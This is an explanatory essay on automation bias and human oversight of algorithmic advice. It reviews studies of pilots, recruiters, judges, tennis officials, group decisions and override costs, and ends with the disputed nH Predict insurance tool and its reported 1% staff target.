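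The second comparison shows only a correlation, so it does not establish that airlines should try to make pilots feel accountable. The researchers randomly chose which pilots to hold accountable, but they could not control which pilots felt accountable. Pilots who feel accountable may be more conscientious in general, and would then check more whatever anyone told them.

For example, suppose half of all pilots are conscientious and check the automation 80% of the time, while the other half check it 40% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of the conscientious pilots say they feel accountable, compared with 20% of the others, and that feeling accountable doesn't change how often anyone checks. Pilots who feel accountable will check 72% of the time, and those who don't will check 48% of the time. A researcher would find a difference of 24 percentage points, even though making more pilots feel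 accountable wouldn't make them check more often.

How pilots perform could also affect how accountable they feel. Checking every instrument may make a pilot feel more accountable, while a pilot who has made an error may prefer to think that the automation was in control.

The random comparison doesn't prove that accountability has no effect on pilots. Pilots already answer to their airline, regulator and passengers, so an experimenter's request for an explanation may add very little. Kupfer and colleagues say Skitka's team encountered a related problem because people in experiments generally expect someone to evaluate them. If the comparison group also feels watched, an experiment will underestimate the effect of accountability.

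Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any review based on explanations. A pilot could honestly justify shutting down an engine by citing a warning light that never came on, and a reviewer relying only on that explanation would conclude that the pilot had checked.

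### A warning compared with a reminder of responsibility

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether the kind of instruction an employer might give would make people check an AI's ranking of job applicants. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

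The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages about individual applicants, so the software's record of the pages they opened showed how much they checked.

One group received only basic information about the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that verifying the ratings was essential. The researchers cited to the third group the European data protection law that restricts fully automated decisions, and told them that they were responsible for the selection, had to verify the ratings, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

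| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Detailed pages opened, second job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 8.3 | 8.4 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 14.8 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

For the first job, people who read the warning opened almost seven more detailed pages than those given basic information. For the second job, the warned group opened about twice as many transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations as the basic group, but the difference in detailed pages could have been due to chance. People who read about their responsibility did not check significantly more than the basic group for either job, though they were more likely to agree that they had checked because they felt responsible.

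This result is weaker evidence against accountability than it looks. For the first job, the responsibility group opened 2.2 more detailed pages than the basic group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more, so the true effect could be as large as the one Kupfer and colleagues measured for the warning. The warned group opened about 4.7 more pages than the responsibility group, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that a warning works better than a reminder of responsibility.

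Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the legal reminder may have failed because it made people responsible for the outcome, here the selection decision, while other research finds benefits when people are responsible for the process. But the instructions also covered the process, telling participants that they had to verify the ratings and would have to explain their reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the reminder, unlike the warning, gave people no reason to expect errors in the ratings.

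Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices. The warned group rated their own decisions higher than the basic group did (4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72), but they did not pick significantly more of the right applicants. Across all participants, those who opened more detailed pages chose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. As with the pilots, this may reflect the kind of person who checks. Careful people could both open more pages and make better use of them. If so, getting everyone else to open more pages would help less than the correlation suggests.

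The task also left little room for improvement. If both overrated applicants were among the dashboard's top five, someone who accepted that list would have made three correct choices. People with only basic information averaged more than four correct choices, which suggests that many were already catching errors. Either instruction could have a different effect on a recruiter with 200 applications and other work to finish.

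### Judges before an election

Elected judges answer to voters, who are quite unlike the audience Lerner and Tetlock recommend. Voters rarely see how a judge reached a bail decision, but they may well hear about a defendant who commits a crime after being freed. Judges can also guess which mistake will anger voters more.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) used competitive elections to study whether public scrutiny makes judges use an algorithm more effectively. They analysed 38,953 bail cases that came before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges were up for re-election in 2017, and they compared changes in these judges' decisions around the election with changes among the other 38.

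The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of the cases. Over the whole period, 67% of these defendants were free at some point before their case ended. Of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail until their case ended. Judges therefore went against recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release.

Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the election, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct (missing court or being rearrested) barely changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

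The pattern fits the prediction that accountable people lean towards the decision they can most easily defend. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an election would increase the extra penalty for releasing someone against a recommendation to detain, so judges would detain more people without learning anything new about them. The return to normal suggests that scrutiny hadn't persuaded judges that the algorithm was right.

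However, scrutiny in this study always coincides with an election campaign. A judge who wants to look tough on crime will detain more high-risk defendants before an election, and those are the people the algorithm recommends detaining. The judge's adherence rate would rise even without looking at the recommendations. This explanation would be weaker if judges had also followed release recommendations more often, but the increase that Angelova and colleagues report concerns detention.

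The misconduct finding is also not decisive, because Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct among all defendants, most of whom the change did not affect. Suppose judges detained an extra 10 out of every 100 defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. That would be only 2 out of every 100 defendants overall. If 40% of those extra detainees would otherwise have missed court or been rearrested, the overall misconduct rate would fall by 0.8 percentage points, which would be difficult to detect with 17 judges facing election. The study gives no sign that scrutiny made judges' decisions much better, but it can't rule out a small improvement.

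### Tennis officials whom a machine could overrule

Professional tennis offers a clearer test because cameras record whether each call was right. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied how officials changed their calls after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. David Almog also ran the Upwork experiment, in which workers rejected good advice when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

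Officials called balls in or out without advice from Hawk-Eye, which was used to review their calls afterward. From 2006, players could challenge a call, and the system's reconstruction then appeared on a large screen for the whole stadium to see. A call that it contradicted was reversed immediately. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when it failed, so officials worked under an almost constant threat of public correction.

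Almog and colleagues examined 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from tournaments where Hawk-Eye was already recording the ball but players couldn't yet challenge calls. Once players could challenge, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it.

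Tennis officials may have come to prefer wrongly calling a ball "in" to wrongly calling it "out" because, under the rules, correcting the first mistake is less likely to cause an argument. If an official wrongly lets play continue, a reversal usually settles the point at once. An "out" call stops the rally, and if Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it. That decision depends on whether the player could have returned the ball, which players can dispute.

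The shift made the closest calls slightly worse overall if similar numbers of balls landed on each side of the line. For every 100 balls just outside and 100 just inside, officials would have made about 8.6 more mistakes of one kind and 4.1 fewer of the other, a net increase of 4 to 5. These figures cover the officials' first calls, before successful challenges corrected some of them.

Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, however, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the true change could plausibly range from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5. This is good evidence that officials did not take much less care once a machine could correct them. Errors on shots other than serves fell by 2.3 points (with a standard error of 1.2), which is some sign of greater care, but errors on serves hardly changed. Almog and colleagues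 suggest that paying more attention may help more with slower shots.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so those that adopted it might have differed in other ways. When the researchers compared only events they observed both with and without challenges, the shift between the two kinds of error was still sizable, but the estimate was less precise. A senior official also told them that umpires' training and assessment had not changed substantially, and for the first couple of years the assessments did not use Hawk-Eye's data. The umpires therefore seem to have been responding more to the prospect of public reversal than to their managers.

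Changes within matches support this interpretation. After a reversal, officials shifted their next close calls in the direction that would avoid repeating the mistake, and they shifted more after a mistaken "out" call. Differences between tournaments cannot explain a change partway through a match. Almog and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies of professional baseball, where umpires adjusted their decisions in response to a new challenge system.

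No tournament introduced human review of the same kind, so the tennis results don't show that officials react differently to a machine than to a human reviewer. The officials also couldn't follow the system's answer, because it appeared only after they made the call, whereas a radiologist who sees an AI's result before deciding can choose to agree with it.

Whether this kind of accountability is worth paying for depends on which mistakes matter most. Almog and colleagues calculated how much a tournament should be willing to spend on review, first assuming that officials would make the same calls as before and then using the calls they actually made. If both kinds of uncorrected mistake are equally bad and correcting a mistake costs nothing, the change in officials' calls justifies spending about 32% more. But if an uncorrected "in" mistake does more than about four times as much harm as an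 uncorrected "out" mistake, the change makes review worth less than if officials had kept making the same calls.

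## Whether a second person catches the error

An organisation can add a second reviewer rather than try to make the first more careful. Suppose two loan officers check each of a lending system's recommendations, and each would miss 40% of the wrong ones. If they miss errors independently, 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4) will get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 40% will get past both, the same as with one officer.

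Two officers can miss the same errors even if they never speak, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each officer misses 10% of the obvious ones and 70% of the subtle ones. Each officer misses 40% of all errors, and both miss 1% of the obvious ones and 49% of the subtle ones, or 25% of the total. Showing both officers the same recommendation can raise that rate, since it gives them the same number to anchor on or the same reason to stop looking.

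The 16% figure also depends on a rule that one objection is enough to stop a recommendation. Under that rule, two officers would also reject more correct recommendations than one would. If each officer objects to 5% of the correct recommendations, the pair could reject almost 10% of them.

### Two-person crews in the flight simulator

Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, using the simulated flight task from the experiment with gauges and an automated aid. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot operated the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events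 and gave six wrong instructions.

Across both crews and solo students, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick drew the same conclusion when they published the experiment in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

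The experiment was large enough to rule out the ideal case, in which crew members make independent errors and either can correct the other's. If solo students followed about 54% of the wrong instructions, crews in that case would have followed only about 29%. A comparison of 48 crews with 48 individuals would very probably have detected that difference, which is one and a half instructions out of six, but it could easily have missed a benefit of half an instruction.

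The co-pilots were also limited as checkers because they had sums to do and, if they noticed a problem, could only tell the pilot. A checker who had no other task and could stop an action might catch more errors.

Skitka also varied the instructions. Some students were told that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and others were told that they had to. A third group was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and was told to check every instruction from the aid.

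| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check the aid | 3.84 (64%) |
| Had to check the aid | 3.31 (55%) |
| Learned about automation bias and had to check | 2.59 (43%) |

Students who learned about automation bias made significantly fewer commission errors than those given either of the other kinds of training, but they still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The training had no effect on omission errors. This may be because an instruction from the aid gives people an obvious moment to check it, whereas they have to watch the gauges throughout to catch an unannounced event. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, which made no difference.

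A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center tested professional pilots in a more realistic simulator, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. All the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the study shows that professional crews can show automation bias, but not whether they make fewer errors than a solo pilot would.

### Checking after a reliable partner

A second reviewer may also put in less effort because someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Other research has found that people work harder when others are present, particularly on simple tasks. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner performs well, and when one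 person's work duplicates another's. All three conditions are present when an experienced colleague checks the same cases and signs the same form.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023) summarises an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

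The 2023 study replaced the first checker with a robot arm. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that students moved across each board, which let the software record how much of it they inspected. Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that the robot had supposedly inspected already, with the defects marked in red. The marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80.

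Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups uncovered about as much of each board, spent about as long on it, and reported trying equally hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw.

That explanation is an inference, because the experiment did not measure attention. The difference in defects found also would not have been significant in a test that allowed for a change in either direction. The experiment had no group that worked after a human inspector, so it cannot show whether the students were loafing, as people do with a human partner, or had come to trust a reliable machine. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a partner who rarely makes mistakes leaves few for anyone else to find.

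The robot also did far more good than harm. It correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects, while students working alone found about 77 (80%). If the students in the robot group kept its correct marks, the combined total was about 94. Fully attentive students would have raised that to about 95, so the loss of attention led to roughly one more missed defect. A manager would have good reason to keep the robot, but should not expect people to check as thoroughly as they would without it.

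### Groups that discuss the advice

Loan committees and parole boards discuss a case and reach a joint decision, which gives members a chance to correct each other. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested whether deciding as a group helps people use an algorithm's advice. Online participants read about six criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They saw predictions from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used. Of the participants, 93 decided alone and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, talking in a chat room until they agreed.

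| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the tool when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the tool when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the tool more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The tool was right about only 57% of the defendants, so the extra errors that groups accepted almost cancelled out the extra correct answers. With a tool that was right 90% of the time, the same shift would have made groups about 10 percentage points more accurate than individuals. Discussion did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, so whether it improved accuracy depended on how often the tool was right.

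One possible reason for the shift is that some members used the tool as a tiebreaker. "Since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote in the chat logs. This rule makes a pair more likely than one person to follow a wrong recommendation. Suppose again that each of two people independently misses 40% of wrong recommendations. Both will miss the error 16% of the time, and exactly one will miss it 48% of the time. If the tool settles every disagreement, the pair will follow 64% of the wrong recommendations.

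Tie-breaking could account for most of what Chiang and colleagues found. By the end of the experiment, 43 of the 92 groups had only two members, mostly because someone had dropped out. If each member leaned towards the tool's answer as often as people who worked alone, pairs used the tool to break ties, and groups of three went with the majority, then groups would have followed wrong advice about 65% of the time and right advice about 77%, close to the actual 68% and 76%. This check is rough because it treats members' opinions as independent and the published results do not separate pairs from groups of three.

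Chiang and colleagues offer other possible explanations. Many discussions began with the tool's prediction, which may have anchored everyone's judgment, and some members kept reminding the others of it. People may also go along with others when a decision is hard.

The one clear advantage of groups was a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, but for groups the gap was only 1.8 points. Groups were not significantly fairer on the study's other measures, such as whether they gave the same answer for two defendants who differed only in race.

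Evidence from real teams is limited. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on an algorithm for child protection workers, compared decision-making teams whose size varied from day to day. The algorithm improved equity more in larger teams than in smaller ones, but it did not improve efficiency detectably more. Observers of the discussions thought team members had encouraged each other to keep using the tool. Everyone in the study worked in teams, so it cannot show how an individual would have done.

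### One person against the colleagues and the system

A member who spots an error helps the group only if they speak up and the others listen. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups accept the tool's advice when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member confidently disagrees. In one discussion, a participant who was unsure whether a defendant would reoffend pointed out that the tool predicted he would. Another member disagreed because it was only the defendant's second offence and he had committed the first as a juvenile. The other two quickly agreed with that member.

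This example shows that a lone dissenter can win, but not how often. Participants saw the tool's prediction before the discussion and did not record their own opinions first, so nobody can count the dissenters who gave way or stayed silent. In the most relevant measurement, groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the tool's advice (4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81). That fits the conjecture, but members could also have become more confident because others agreed with them. The error counts in the crew experiment likewise do not show whether a co-pilot noticed a problem and failed to mention it.

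Dissenters may give way because they fear blame for being wrong, but they may also have good reason to doubt themselves. Suppose a doctor thinks a scan is clear, while two colleagues and an AI system all think it shows a tumour, and each of the four is right 70% of the time. If all four judgments are independent, and scans with and without tumours are equally common, there is an 84% chance that the scan shows a tumour, so the doctor should give way. But if the colleagues have only repeated what the system reported, there is only one independent opinion on each side and the chance is 50%. The doctor will often be unable to tell which is the case, particularly if everyone saw the system's answer before giving their own.

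More varied groups might produce more dissent. Chiang and colleagues classified 13 of their groups as highly diverse because the members had weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge in opposing ways. These groups followed the tool 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, but were not reliably more accurate. This result is tentative because so few groups were highly diverse.

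### Assigning someone to disagree

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the group's view whether or not they believe the argument. Earlier research found that this can improve decisions, but that people who play the part may worry about being accepted by the group and are less persuasive than people who really disagree.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date, as a devil's advocate. The 350 participants, in 120 groups, again predicted reoffending with the help of an algorithm. This time each participant made a private prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and the group then decided by majority vote. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, the model argued against either the algorithm or the group's initial majority,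 and it either posted three criticisms at the start or joined in throughout the discussion.

Only one of the four versions significantly improved accuracy. When the model argued against the algorithm throughout the discussion, groups did better by the equivalent of perhaps five to seven percentage points. The evidence is thin, because the confidence interval ran from almost no effect to twice that size, and testing four versions raises the chance that one will appear to work by luck. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, the problem the devil's advocate was meant to solve. Arguing against the majority made no detectable difference.

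The version that helped most was also bad for morale. Participants who worked with it wrote the longest discussions and made the most accurate decisions, but rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.82 out of 5) than participants with no devil's advocate did (4.41). An organisation that judged such a tool by asking staff whether it had helped might drop the version that worked best. Some participants grew tired of the model and began to ignore it when it repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had. A newer model might avoid these failings, but this experiment cannot show whether it would be more persuasive.

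### When everyone gets the same advice

Shared advice can make a group less effective even if its members never meet. In experiments reported in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike. Some "unique human knowledge" (what a person knows that the AI does not) was lost. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups whose members had AI advice were far less effective than groups whose members had none.

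Advice that makes each person more accurate can make a group less accurate. Suppose nine people vote on a question, and each has an independent 65% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 83% of the time, because one person's mistakes are often outvoted. If all nine instead always follow an AI that is right 75% of the time, each person's accuracy rises to 75%, but the group's falls to 75%, because everyone is now wrong about the same questions. Real people do not follow advice every time, so the loss would usually be smaller. An employer who measured only individual accuracy would miss it.

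A second person is less likely to catch an error if everyone is given the same answer before forming their own. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulations that combined the diagnoses of medical professionals with those of five AI models, using more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and models did best. People and models can correct each other if they make different mistakes, which is more likely if the people haven't seen the models' answers.

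Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the advice each person receives, which worked well for individuals and groups in their tests. Another possibility is to show people several AI opinions. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who predicted incomes were right about 74% of the time with advice from three AIs and 71% with advice from one. Advice from three AIs also helped on a task about dating, but not significantly on one about reoffending. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one on the income or dating tasks.

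An organisation can also keep the first human judgment separate from the AI's and call in a second person only when the two differ. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses this procedure using six datasets on topics including medical diagnosis, deepfakes and geopolitical forecasting. According to a summary by Berger (2024), the procedure did better than showing people the AI's advice in every dataset, because it kept more of the AI's correct answers.

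Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first person, the AI and the second person are each wrong 20% of the time, independently. The first person and the AI will agree on a wrong answer in 4% of cases and disagree in 32%. If the second person decides the cases where they disagree, a fifth of those decisions will be wrong, which adds 6.4%. The total error rate is 10.4%, about half that of any of them alone, and 68% of cases don't need a second person.

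The procedure can produce more errors than the AI alone if the AI is much better than the people. If each person is wrong 40% of the time and the AI only 10%, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 21%, about twice the AI's own rate. The calculation assumes that the second person judges the case independently. A tie-breaker who knows which answer came from the AI could side with it, as some of the groups in the chat rooms did.

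## How targets, forms and approvals change the cost of an override

A reviewer who has found an error still has to get the override through the organisation's procedures. A loan officer might be able to accept the lending system's answer with one click, but have to write a paragraph and wait for a manager's signature to reject it. The officer has to do this extra work even when the override is right, whereas people are mostly blamed for overrides that turn out badly.

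### How each rule enters the decision

Suppose a wrong decision costs the officer as much trouble as 60 minutes of extra work, whether the officer followed the system or overrode it. Call this cost L, and let k be the number of minutes an override takes. If r is the officer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, then

expected cost of following = r × L

expected cost of overriding = (1 − r) × L + k

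and overriding is the cheaper choice only if

r > ½ + k ÷ (2 × L)

With no form, the officer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. With a 12-minute form, the officer overrides only if the chance that the recommendation is wrong is above 60%, and a 30-minute form raises that threshold to 75%. If the form takes an hour, the officer gains nothing by overriding, even when the recommendation is certainly wrong.

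L is the officer's own loss from a mistake, which may be far smaller than the applicant's. An officer who will never hear from a wrongly refused applicant might put L at only 10 minutes, in which case the 12-minute form is enough to stop every override. The same form can therefore have little effect on decisions that other people examine and a large effect on those that nobody follows up.

Organisations have several other ways to make overriding more expensive:

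| Rule | When the operator pays | Cost of a correct override |
|---|---|---|
| Extra typing or written reasons | At every override | Same as for a wrong one |
| Supervisor's approval | At every override, with nothing gained if the supervisor refuses | Lower if the supervisor can recognise a good override |
| Audit of overrides | Only if an auditor picks the case | Low if the operator documented the reasons well |
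| Target tied to the system's output | When total deviations approach the limit | Same as for a wrong one |

When an override needs a supervisor's approval, the officer may spend time on a request that is refused. If the supervisor refuses half of all requests regardless of merit, a 12-minute request is worthwhile only when the officer is at least 70% sure the system is wrong. But approval also spreads responsibility, so an officer who fears blame may be more willing to override with a supervisor's signature than without one.

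The expected burden of an audit depends on how likely it is and how often people fail. If an agency audited one override in 20, officers failed about 70% of the time, as in the ICE audit, and each failure was equivalent to 200 minutes of extra work, the expected burden would be about 7 minutes per override.

A target works more like a budget. Suppose a bank lets each officer override the system in up to 5% of cases each month. The first few overrides bring no penalty, but an officer who has used up the allowance by the 20th has a strong reason to accept every recommendation for the rest of the month. Officers may also save overrides early in the month in case they find a clearer error later.

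Many organisations ask for reasons only when people disagree with the system. This makes agreeing less work, even if nobody intends to encourage it. If the officer had to spend 12 minutes explaining every decision, agreeing would no longer save time, and the threshold for an override would return to 50%. Asking for reasons only for overrides is popular because it saves time. If people override the system in 50 of 1,000 cases and each explanation takes two minutes, explaining only the overrides takes 100 minutes, while explaining every decision takes more than 33 hours.

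A better defence of the rule is that having to write a reason may stop an officer from overriding on a whim, and that the organisation can learn from the written reasons what its system misses. Whether the form does more good than harm depends on which overrides it deters. In the formula, it deters the overrides the officer is least sure about, but an overconfident officer will still fill it in for bad overrides.

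### When following the advice takes effort

Following advice sometimes takes more effort than ignoring it. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied hotels where pricing software recommended room prices to managers. The old price stayed in place until a manager changed it, so a manager who did nothing was ignoring the advice.

The paper argues that this effort creates a conflict between the manager and the software, because the software is meant to get the room price right, while the manager also wants to avoid the trouble of changing it. For example, suppose a room is priced at €100, the best price is €106, and the manager ignores recommended changes smaller than €10. An accurate recommendation of €106 has no effect. A recommendation of €112 might prompt the manager to act, but accepting it would make the room €6 too expensive.

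Garcia and colleagues concluded that the recommendations were biased in this strategic way and led managers to set worse prices. A manager who learns that the software exaggerates has good reason to discount its advice, even when the recommended price is right. Managers in such a hotel might seldom follow the recommendations because changing a price is troublesome, because they distrust exaggerated advice or because they disagree about demand, and no one could tell which from a log of prices alone.

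In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023) analysed seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommended markdowns and managers could set different prices. Managers responsible for Zara's own stores departed from the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction.

If overriding the software were always more tiring than following it, a heavier workload should have made both groups follow it more. Perhaps busy managers fall back on what is most familiar, which for some was their old way of setting prices. The study can't establish this, because clearance sales with many prices to set may differ from others in ways that also affect how good the advice looks.

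Zara's managers also followed the software more closely when it predicted that a product would sell out before the sale ended. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca think this is because managers focused more on stock and sales than on revenue, which the software was designed to increase. Two changes that drew managers' attention to revenue raised adherence without penalising anyone for an override. A measure that managers see every day can therefore influence them even if it isn't a formal target.

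### Clerks in Poland and judges in Pennsylvania

Clerks in Poland's job centres very rarely changed the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people, and they had to justify any change in writing. From 2014, the software placed each person in one of three profiles based on answers to a questionnaire, and the profile determined which kinds of help the person could receive. People in the third profile, whom the system classed as furthest from finding work, had access to little help.

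According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher who studied the system, attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The first two reasons make overriding difficult or risky for clerks, while the third is trust in the answer.

Requiring clerks to give written reasons may have contributed to the low override rate, but there was no comparison group of clerks who could override without giving them. The rate may also understate disagreement, since a clerk who expected the wrong profile could have steered the interview towards different answers without recording an override. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the profiling the following year.

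Judges in Pennsylvania could disregard a risk assessment instrument for sentencing with little consequence for themselves. They had no supervisor to approve their sentences and no adherence target to meet. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials about the instrument. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time".

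Judges could easily ignore the tool, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to. Pruss argues that the reasons lie in three features of the court system rather than in distrust of algorithms. Counties had different customs for preparing reports on defendants before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool after years of opposition, and information about it often failed to reach judges. Some judges were therefore ignoring a tool they had barely encountered, rather than rejecting recommendations they had received.

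The contrast with Poland suggests that paperwork may discourage overrides, but clerks and judges differ in many other ways. Judges have high status, secure positions and a tradition of independence. If Pennsylvania had required a written reason for every departure, judges might have followed the advice more often, or they might have continued to depart from it and given a perfunctory reason each time, such as "not helpful".

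### What nH Predict estimates

The best-known dispute about a target concerns nH Predict, a tool used in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The tool comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, report that it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It then estimates the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date.

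An estimated length of stay is a prediction. It works like a recommendation about when to stop paying only if the insurer expects its staff to end coverage around the predicted end of the stay.

Ross and Herman describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder whose predicted nursing home stay was 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage. A federal judge later found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars, but that finding did not establish whether insurers generally let the prediction tool decide.

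NaviHealth told STAT that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan. It said it uses the tool only as a guide, to tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a group that has reviewed many such denials, said that in practice the estimate becomes "a hard-and-fast rule".

### The reported 1% target

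In November 2023, STAT reported on a performance target for naviHealth's staff. Potter (2026) writes that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool had projected. According to Brown (2023), who summarised STAT's reporting for a legal newspaper, the company had told former employees that it could discipline or fire them for missing the target.

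Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth that month. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) goes further than Brown's summary and alleges that the company actually disciplines and fires employees who deviate from the tool, even if a patient needs more care. In one place it alleges this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but may not yet be able to prove.

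UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the complaint's paragraphs about the target and the discipline. It rejects each one in a single sentence, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the target's existence, its size, or what happened to people who missed it.

If the target existed, its effect would depend heavily on whether it applied to each patient or to an average, and neither Brown nor Potter says which. One per cent of Walter's 16.6 days is about four hours. Recovery times vary far more than that, so staff could meet such a target for each patient only by treating the prediction as the discharge date.

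A 1% target would leave more room for extensions if it applied to a coordinator's average. A care coordinator with 50 patients like Walter would have 830 predicted days and a margin of about 8 days. One patient who needed nine extra days would use up the whole margin unless others left early, so each extension would make the next one harder. If the predictions were right on average but individual stays typically differed from them by about 5 days, the coordinator's total would fall within 1% only about one time in five when patients stayed as long as they needed. For a group of 5,000 patients, random differences would mostly cancel out, and the total would fall within 1% about 98% of the time. A company-wide target could therefore be a reasonable check on the tool's accuracy, but the same percentage applied to one coordinator would put heavy pressure on decisions about individual patients.

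The company's denial and the reported target could both be true. A medical director might make every coverage decision using Medicare's criteria, while the coordinators who assess patients and advise the director have a target based on the tool. The tool would then affect what coordinators told the director without formally deciding anything. Coordinators would also see the target much more clearly than the harm from meeting it, because a long stay would count against them immediately, while a patient who went home too early might never complain.

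### The "90% error rate"

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This is the share of appealed denials that it says, again on information and belief, were reversed within the company or by a federal administrative law judge. The company denies this too. The figure has spread widely on social media, but it doesn't measure how many of the tool's predictions are wrong.

The complaint adds that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures applied to the same 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Those 18 reversals would show that some denials were wrong, but not how many of the 9,980 unchallenged denials were. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate for all denials, but many of them may be too ill to appeal.

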